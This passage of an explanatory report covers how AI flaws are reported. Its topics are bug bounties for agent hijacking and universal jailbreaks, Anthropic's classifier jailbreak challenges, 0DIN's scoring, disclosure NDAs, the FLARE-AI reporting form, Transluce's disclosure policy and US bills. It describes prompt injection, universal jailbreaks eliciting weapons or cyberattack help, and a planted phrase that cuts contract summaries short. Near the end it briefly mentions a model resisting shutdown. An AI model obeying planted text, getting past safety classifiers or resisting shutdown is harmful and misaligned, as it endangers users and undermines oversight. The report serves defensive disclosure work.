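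### What the safety programme accepts

The first category covers agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can reliably hijack someone else's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. EchoLeak would closely fit this description. OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent performing a prohibited action on OpenAI's website at scale, or any other harmful action if the finder can show that the harm is plausible and material.

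The other categories are less like the failures in the earlier cases. They cover outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account controls, such as a ban.

OpenAI's bug bounty program for abuse and safety risks excludes jailbreaks, such as prompts that make a model use rude language or give information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. But OpenAI will consider any flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific, practical fix, so a serious jailbreak might qualify. To earn the full $7,500, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

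Under these rules, the person who first noticed the seahorse failure would presumably have earned nothing. The blocked name hidden in an image is a harder case, because a stranger's text stopped ChatGPT from working for the user but didn't make it leak anything or take a harmful action.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Its announcement doesn't specify the number of trials, which makes a large difference to whether a report qualifies.

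Suppose an analyst runs an attack ten times and accepts the report if it works at least five times. If the attack's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. For a trigger that works 30% of the time, the chance of exactly five successes in ten trials is 252 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵, or 10.3%. The chance of six or more is 4.7%, so the trigger passes about 15% of the time, although its true rate is well below the threshold.

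The table shows the chance that triggers with different success rates work in at least half of the trials.

| True success rate | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.0% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 24.5% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 58.8% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 94.3% | 98.3% |

More trials reduce both kinds of mistake. With ten trials, the analyst wrongly rejects a trigger that works 60% of the time in about one case in six; with 100 trials, in fewer than one in 50. But extra trials hardly help when the true rate is exactly 50%, because the result stays close to a coin toss. Strong evidence that the rate is above 50% would require at least 9 successes out of 10, or 59 out of 100.

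A finder can also overstate how reliably a trigger works by running several sets of trials and submitting only the best one. If a trigger works 30% of the time, the best of three sets of ten trials has a 39% chance of containing at least five successes. The company can prevent this by running its own trials and ignoring the finder's count.

The success rate also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. Suppose a planted instruction works 90% of the time when the user asks for a summary of new email and 10% of the time for other requests. Its overall rate is 50% if half of the test requests ask for that summary, and lower if fewer do. A useful report would therefore include the user's request along with the planted text.

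The 50% rule helps a company decide which reports to investigate first, but a trigger that doesn't meet it can still be dangerous. If a trigger works 30% of the time, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Private bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic usually exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties, but they reward universal jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. In its July notice, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for one from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn the full amount, a participant must defeat OpenAI's fixed set of biosafety tests, though OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. The programme started with GPT-5.5 and moved on to GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

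Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that pays up to $35,000. Participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with its current classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions that they must get the model to answer. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, as graded by Anthropic's internal marking scheme.

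A fixed set of questions makes a universal jailbreak easier to define. The finder has to show that one technique works on many of the questions, and the company can compare submissions. Keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from using them as a guide to what is most dangerous.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In 2025, Anthropic opened a similar test to the public to learn how well its constitutional classifiers could withstand determined attempts to get past them. Anthropic trained these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Under these rules, for instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

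Before its public jailbreak challenge, Anthropic tested a prototype of its safety system in a private bounty. JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* reports that participants received ten forbidden questions and had to get detailed answers to all of them. No participant used a single jailbreak to get all ten answers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of the public challenge, which had eight levels. Anthropic later reported tests of a successor system.

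| | Private test of the prototype | Public challenge | Tests of the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Not reported |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | Over 300,000 chat interactions | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline | None |
| Rewards | None | $55,000 to four teams | Not reported |

Two of the four winning teams passed all eight levels by using several different jailbreaks. A third had a universal jailbreak, and the fourth had one that was nearly universal. The public challenge therefore led to the discovery of a universal jailbreak, which private testers had not found in more than 3,000 hours. But the private testers worked on a prototype that refused too many harmless questions, so it may also have been harder to break than the version the public faced.

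For the same reason, the successor's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The public challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 300,000 interactions. If each attempt on the successor had the same 1 in 300,000 chance of success, the chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts would be about 52%. This comparison is rough because an "attempt" and an "interaction" may not be the same thing, and skilled testers learn from their failures instead of guessing at random.

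Other results suggest an improvement. Having one classifier read the question and answer together, instead of checking them separately, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers. In 198,000 attempts on the finished system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, though it wasn't a universal jailbreak.

The false positive rate also fell. The original classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, while the successor's rate was 0.05% during a month of real use. Attack results mean little without the false positive rate, because a classifier could prevent every jailbreak by blocking everything.

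Anthropic also found that jailbreaks that get past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. Some reduced a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to as little as 32%. A bounty that counts any forbidden answer as a success would not measure this loss, which is one reason to grade answers for detail and accuracy.

### What finders may publish

Anthropic's programmes have very different rules on secrecy. Members of the biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

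The Fable 5 programme, which Anthropic launched on HackerOne after restoring the model, is much more open. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, but the programme pays nothing. Anthropic has a separate bounty for security flaws in its infrastructure and code, which excludes jailbreaks.

| | Biology bounty | Fable 5 programme | Security bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
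| Reward | Up to $35,000 | None | Paid |
| NDA | Required | Not required | Not mentioned in the policy |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

The biology bounty's NDA seems to conflict with Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. A member of the bounty who did so might break the NDA, because the ban on disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme has no stated exception for other developers. Such an exception would be most useful for universal jailbreaks, since some of them work on several companies' models.

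OpenAI's rules differ between programmes too. In 2024, its security bounty required finders to keep quiet until the company authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report. AI Frontiers quotes much stricter terms from the biology bounty, whose NDA covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

### 0DIN's score

A finder who can't reach the developer may be able to sell a jailbreak to someone else. 0DIN pays bounties for jailbreaks of many companies' models and scores each jailbreak with the formula given earlier. The share of companies affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, the share of subjects for 30%, and answer quality for the other 30%.

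In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, five standard tests determine whether a finding qualifies for a reward. Four concern illegal drugs and chemical or biological weapons, and an answer must score at least 70%. The fifth measures how much of a passage from the first *Harry Potter* novel the model copies, and the threshold is 80%. A jailbreak that works only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere doesn't qualify, because 0DIN considers those models too easy to break.

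Because Anthropic's severity scale starts with capability gain, which 0DIN's formula leaves out, the two can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. Take two invented examples, scored on 5 companies, 31 models and 5 subjects:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Models affected | 24 of 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Subjects | 4 of 5 | Can't be adapted, so counts as 0 |
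| Answer quality | 80% | 95% |
| What an attacker gains | Nothing that other tools can't provide | Software flaws that no other tool can find |
| 0DIN's score | 8.5 | 3.4 |

Jailbreak A scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.116 + 0.24 + 0.24) = 8.46, and jailbreak B scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.005 + 0 + 0.285) = 3.40. On Anthropic's scale, jailbreak A would be informational, the lowest level, and jailbreak B would get a high mark for capability gain.

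Both rankings are valid. Jailbreak A exposes a weakness shared by five companies' safeguards, which could matter more if their next models are more capable. Jailbreak B is the more urgent problem for one company today. A bounty based on 0DIN's score encourages people to look for techniques like A, while one based on capability gain would encourage them to look for techniques like B.

### The argument over scope

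Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. An article in AI Frontiers lists Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among them. The article is by Rich Barton-Cooper, who looks for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. Both have a stake in better reporting channels and direct experience of the existing ones.

Part of the developers' case is that jailbreaks are hard to fix. A bounty works well when each report leads to a specific change that lets the company close the case. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023. If a company paid for every forbidden answer, people could also submit endless variations of the same trick, leaving its staff less time for dangerous ones.

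Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim about repair, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, since Anthropic had a repair in place within three weeks, though it produced more false positives. Developers can often fix a particular jailbreak quickly, which is a good reason to accept reports, but the longer-term problem that Google describes remains.

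Google relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the technique that produced it. They received no confirmation that anyone would act on the report. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. Barton-Cooper says he used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

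AI Frontiers also mentions a recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article, from 3 August 2026, describes neither the technique nor the answers. This keeps the method from attackers, but readers can't check whether the jailbreak was universal or how useful the help was. If the claim is correct, the finding would have no obvious place in OpenAI's programmes, because the safety bounty excludes jailbreaks unless OpenAI makes an exception, and the private programme covers biology.

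Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy until a fix is ready, which is easier to justify than exclusion. They object that the NDAs continue afterwards, when there is less to protect besides the company's reputation. They also point out that the companies rate the severity of each finding, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play it down. A participant who disagrees with the rating can't ask other experts to look at the evidence.

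Such terms may drive away some of the people companies most want to attract. AI Frontiers quotes a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". Others may publish their findings on social media instead, or sell them. Anthropic evidently takes the risk of sales seriously, since it pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks of its models.

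Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower NDA. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret permanently, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to publish their marking criteria and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals. Anthropic's Fable 5 programme already allows publication and reports to other developers, but to be paid for a jailbreak of an Anthropic model, researchers still have to join the biology bounty and sign its NDA.

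## FLARE-AI: sending one report to every affected developer

Someone who finds a trigger that works on several developers' models has to contact each developer separately, even if they are free to tell them all. The team that reported glitch tokens to nine providers was unusually thorough; according to Carnegie Mellon University, people who report AI flaws often tell a single vendor. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

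FLARE-AI, short for "Flaw Reporting for AI", is meant to replace all those forms with one. Its developers released the open-source tool as a demo on 1 July 2026, when it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

### The proposal of 2025

FLARE-AI grew out of *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper that Longpre and 33 co-authors published in March 2025. According to Stanford HAI's article about the paper, *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), companies mostly rely on their own staff and approved contractors to test models, but many flaws appear only once millions of people are using the models. Outsiders who find such flaws tend to email the developer and hear nothing more, or to complain on social media, and neither approach ensures a repair.

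The paper's first proposal is a standard flaw report. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the report records the affected system, the time, what happened, how to reproduce it and which policies the behaviour violates. Tags help the recipient decide how urgent the report is.

Developers should open reporting programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A toxicity score that depends on one word would then be in scope. Longpre and Appel consider an email address inadequate for receiving reports, because a finder should be able to stay anonymous and still answer the developer's questions while it works on a fix.

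The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the model's developer, the suppliers of its data, the sites that host it and the companies that build on it. A finder can't know everyone a flaw affects, because companies don't always announce that their products use language models. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set a delay before publication and handle requests for more time.

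A 2024 competition at the DEF CON hacker conference had already tested parts of this approach. Longpre and colleagues write that participants received documents stating what a model was for, backed their reports with statistics, and had an independent panel to mediate disputes. FLARE-AI prepares and sends reports but has no such panel.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

To test whether a model will produce harmful text, a researcher usually has to ask for it, which developers' usage policies forbid. The developer could sue for breach of its terms or close the researcher's account. The 2025 paper therefore asks for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against punitive bans. The technical safe harbour matters even to researchers who don't expect to be sued, because a banned researcher can't check whether the repair works.

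Under the proposal, a company would publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a tester broke them. This is more useful than only promising to protect "good faith" testing, because testers can read the rules beforehand.

It is unclear which developers have granted this protection for tests of a model's behaviour. AI Frontiers warns that existing safe-harbour promises may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels. Even Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 doesn't establish that testers are protected, because a company can allow people to report problems without promising not to sue them.

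The legal problem gets worse when a trigger transfers between companies' models, because a researcher needs a separate promise of legal protection from each company whose model they test. US copyright law exempts some research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe these exemptions as limited.

### Twelve systems and five problems

For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. Some belong to developers and cover only their own products, while others belong to security organisations, government agencies or public databases. The table shows six of them alongside FLARE-AI.

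| Reporting system | Covers | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
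| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Someone reporting one trigger to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC would have to fill in at least 30 fields across four forms, mostly with much the same information in a different arrangement.

The study identifies five recurring problems, and FLARE-AI has an answer to each.

| Problem | Example from the study | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's | A page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
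| Scope is unclear | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its programme accepts three | Accept every kind of flaw and sort them afterwards |
| Forms collect too much or too little | The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53 | Few required fields, and further questions only where they apply |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers tell competitors | Let the finder send one report to many recipients |
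| Forms give little guidance on illegal material | Only one of the 12 has guidance on child sexual abuse material | Ask about it in the first step and refer the finder elsewhere |

Eight of the 12 systems in the comparison, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are credited with sharing and coordination. This is consistent with the fourth row because an organisation gets credit for having a process for sharing reports, whether or not it uses it.

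Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of the form to 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive reports wanted more detail. Some security researchers used the prototype to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes such as adding missing "unknown" options.

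These sessions could show whether the form was usable, but not whether it gets more flaws reported or repaired, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. They also note that most of the experts came from North American and European organisations.

### One report from start to finish

An invented example can illustrate the form's real questions. Suppose a researcher finds a meaningless phrase that makes AI assistants stop summarising a document when they reach it. A dishonest supplier could put the phrase in a contract just before the unfavourable terms. The researcher tests the phrase 40 times on each of three companies' models. The summary stops early in 31 runs on model A, 18 on model B and 6 on model C, and it never stops early without the phrase.

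FLARE-AI has eight steps. The first asks three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm? The researcher knows of no case and answers no.
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it? Yes.
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? No.

If the researcher answered "yes" to the third question, the form would stop the report and direct them to the appropriate authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when it is evidence of a flaw.

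The first two answers determine whether the form classifies the case as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. This case is a vulnerability because an attacker could use the phrase but no harm has occurred. Other cases aren't always as clear. In the paper's sample report, about someone extracting part of the weights of OpenAI's models through the API, the answer to the question about harm is "yes", but another reporter might have called the same work a demonstration.

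In the second step, the researcher gives contact details and identifies the affected systems. The form then links to the three companies' policies so the researcher can point out which rules the behaviour breaks.

The researcher then describes the flaw on the form, chooses its type from categories based on OWASP's lists of AI security risks, and selects possible harms from another list. Because an attacker could use the phrase, the researcher also states what access the attacker would need. In this case, the attacker needs no access to the models and only has to send someone a document.

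The form has optional space for the steps to reproduce the failure, the results of the 40 runs, supporting files and plans for publication. It requires only an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. A report with just those six could easily fail. If the researcher left out the success rates, an analyst at company C might try the phrase five times and have a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The sample report also has a single rating for how common the flaw is, so a researcher whose trigger works at three different rates would need to explain them elsewhere.

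Recipients especially want to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Of the 12 older systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question. In this case, the researcher says they plan to publish later and names the organisations that will receive the report.

In the eighth step, the researcher downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it. The file is in JSON-LD, a text format with labelled fields that a company's software can read directly. FLARE-AI has already selected the developers of models A, B and C, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The researcher can change the selection and should check the databases carefully, because the phrase still works. FLARE-AI is designed to give incident databases only public information and send the technical details to developers.

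Which developers receive the report depends on which systems the finder named. If the phrase also works on model D, which the finder never tried, company D may not hear about it from the form. Someone else has to check whether other models are affected, which is why the connection to CERT/CC matters.

### What worked at launch

The paper describes a system that can send reports to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But according to Zhu and colleagues, users who chose recipients in the July demo got a list and a downloadable report, and the demo could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The researcher in the example might still have had to contact some of the three developers directly.

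CERT/CC was one of the first organisations connected to FLARE-AI, which can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This is the closest existing arrangement to the coordination centre in the 2025 proposal, and it gives a new project the backing of an experienced coordinator.

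In August, AI Frontiers still described FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many reports it has delivered or how many led to a fix.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 14 July the White House announced "Gold Eagle", a government clearinghouse to coordinate work on security problems that AI discovers. Those problems may be ordinary software bugs, whereas FLARE-AI collects flaws in the AI systems themselves.

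### Weak reports and leaks

Easier reporting may bring in many reports that aren't worth reading. A July news article reposted by the site traeai lists this as one of the main challenges for such schemes. Sending each report to every affected developer multiplies the work of reviewing it.

Suppose finders submit 100 reports, five of them serious, and an analyst needs half an hour to check each one.

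| Arrangement | Analysts' time |
|---|---|
| Each report goes to one company | 50 hours |
| Each report goes to 12 companies | 600 hours |
| A centre checks all 100 and forwards the five serious ones to 12 companies | 50 + 30 = 80 hours |

The first arrangement takes little work but leaves 11 companies uninformed. The third takes only slightly more work and informs everyone, provided that the centre recognises the serious reports. FLARE-AI works like the second when finders send reports straight to developers, and like the third when they send them through CERT/CC. In the latter case, CERT/CC would need enough staff who understand language models, and developers would see urgent flaws later because CERT/CC would review the reports first.

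Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, as CERT/CC warns. If each one independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details before the repair, the chance of a leak is 2% with one recipient, 6% with three and 22% with 12. But not telling a company doesn't protect its users from anyone else who finds the trigger. The case for telling all three developers in the example is strong because the researcher has seen the phrase work on their models, but it is weaker for nine others whose models nobody has tested.

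Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore stores no reports centrally, and a finder can create a report without sending it anywhere. This protects the form's server, but recipients still keep copies of the reports they receive.

Users can also be exposed if company A fixes its model and announces the flaw while companies B and C are still fixing theirs, because attackers learn what to try on B and C. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a clearinghouse notify every affected developer at the same time, with the same limited period of secrecy for all of them. The slowest developer could delay publication, so someone has to decide when to stop waiting. FLARE-AI leaves that decision to the finder or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

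### When a developer does nothing

A developer that receives a complete, well-supported report can still ignore it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that even with FAR.AI's contacts in the industry, companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act.

They suspect that some of the silence comes from concern about liability. If a company records a danger, people harmed by its model could later use that record in court to show negligence. If so, a better form won't help by itself. Sending the report to CERT/CC as well might help, because a dated record would then exist outside the company whether or not the company replied.

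Developers in the Frontier Model Forum also have a private channel for sharing information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this channel. At present, an outsider who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to know whether the others will hear about it.

The main pressure on an unresponsive developer is the prospect of publication. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a policy in August 2026 that gives developers advance warning of some flaws and a deadline. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of finding:

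| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A data leak, a universal jailbreak | Flattery, manipulation, hate speech |
| Warning to the developer | Usually before publication | Transluce decides case by case |
| Longest usual delay | 60 days after the warning | None stated |

To count as a security vulnerability, a reproducible flaw must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, and malicious people must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon. It must also have a specific, feasible fix. EchoLeak would easily qualify. Perspective's high score for "I am a gay man" probably wouldn't, because the harm doesn't depend on an attacker. ChatGPT's repeated-word failure is harder to classify, because OpenAI could block the prompt but had no quick way to remove the memorised text.

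The policy's rationale is that advance warning helps only if the developer can use the time to work on a fix. If nobody knows how to stop a model from flattering users, keeping the problem secret leaves users uninformed without bringing a fix any closer. Publishing it may help users choose a safer product and gives attackers little help. The policy's weakness is that Transluce has to judge whether a fix is feasible, and the developer may know better.

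Transluce allows more than 60 days if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other developers when it thinks a vulnerability transfers. It may give no warning to a company that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating, which gives companies a practical reason to protect researchers.

As another exception, Transluce may withhold some of the inputs that cause a failure, then use them to test whether a developer has fixed the general problem or blocked only the examples it was shown. The finder of the contract phrase could likewise withhold a few variants. Such a test would have quickly revealed the limits of OpenAI's first filter on repeated words.

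Transluce designed its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover, so developers can read an evaluator's rules before a dispute begins. The requirement does not oblige developers to respond. An evaluator that has signed an NDA may also be unable to follow its policy in full, and Transluce makes an exception for such agreements.

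### The bill in Congress

A US bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, U.S. Congress, 2026), would direct the standards agency NIST, in consultation with CISA, to run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement* compares the bill's planned database with the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST already runs for software.

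The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) is the version of the bill that the committee adopted. NIST would have to create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution maintain it. NIST would also work with companies, researchers and others on common definitions, ways to rank severity, and norms for when to publish. The text authorises no new money and sets no deadline for the database. Its only deadline is for a report to Congress, due within three years of the bill becoming law.

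The bill defines a flaw in nearly the same words as Longpre and colleagues, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It adds that a flaw doesn't depend on malicious intent or harm, so a toxicity classifier that penalises the word "gay" could have an entry, though it would score zero on CVSS. But an "implicit policy" could cover almost anything a user dislikes, and NIST would have to decide which reports belong in the database.

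The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. In early August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 9333 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it at the committee stage. Ross introduced a similar bill in September 2024, and the committee approved it five days later, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists no later action.

Other bills from the summer of 2026 concern incidents rather than flaws in general. Senator Mark Warner's bill would, among other things, create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would make some reporting compulsory. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, such as a model resisting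 shutdown or someone stealing its weights. A phrase that cuts a contract summary short would probably fall outside Moran's bill. It would fit H.R. 9333's definition of a flaw, but the three developers could still leave the researcher's report unanswered because the programme is voluntary.
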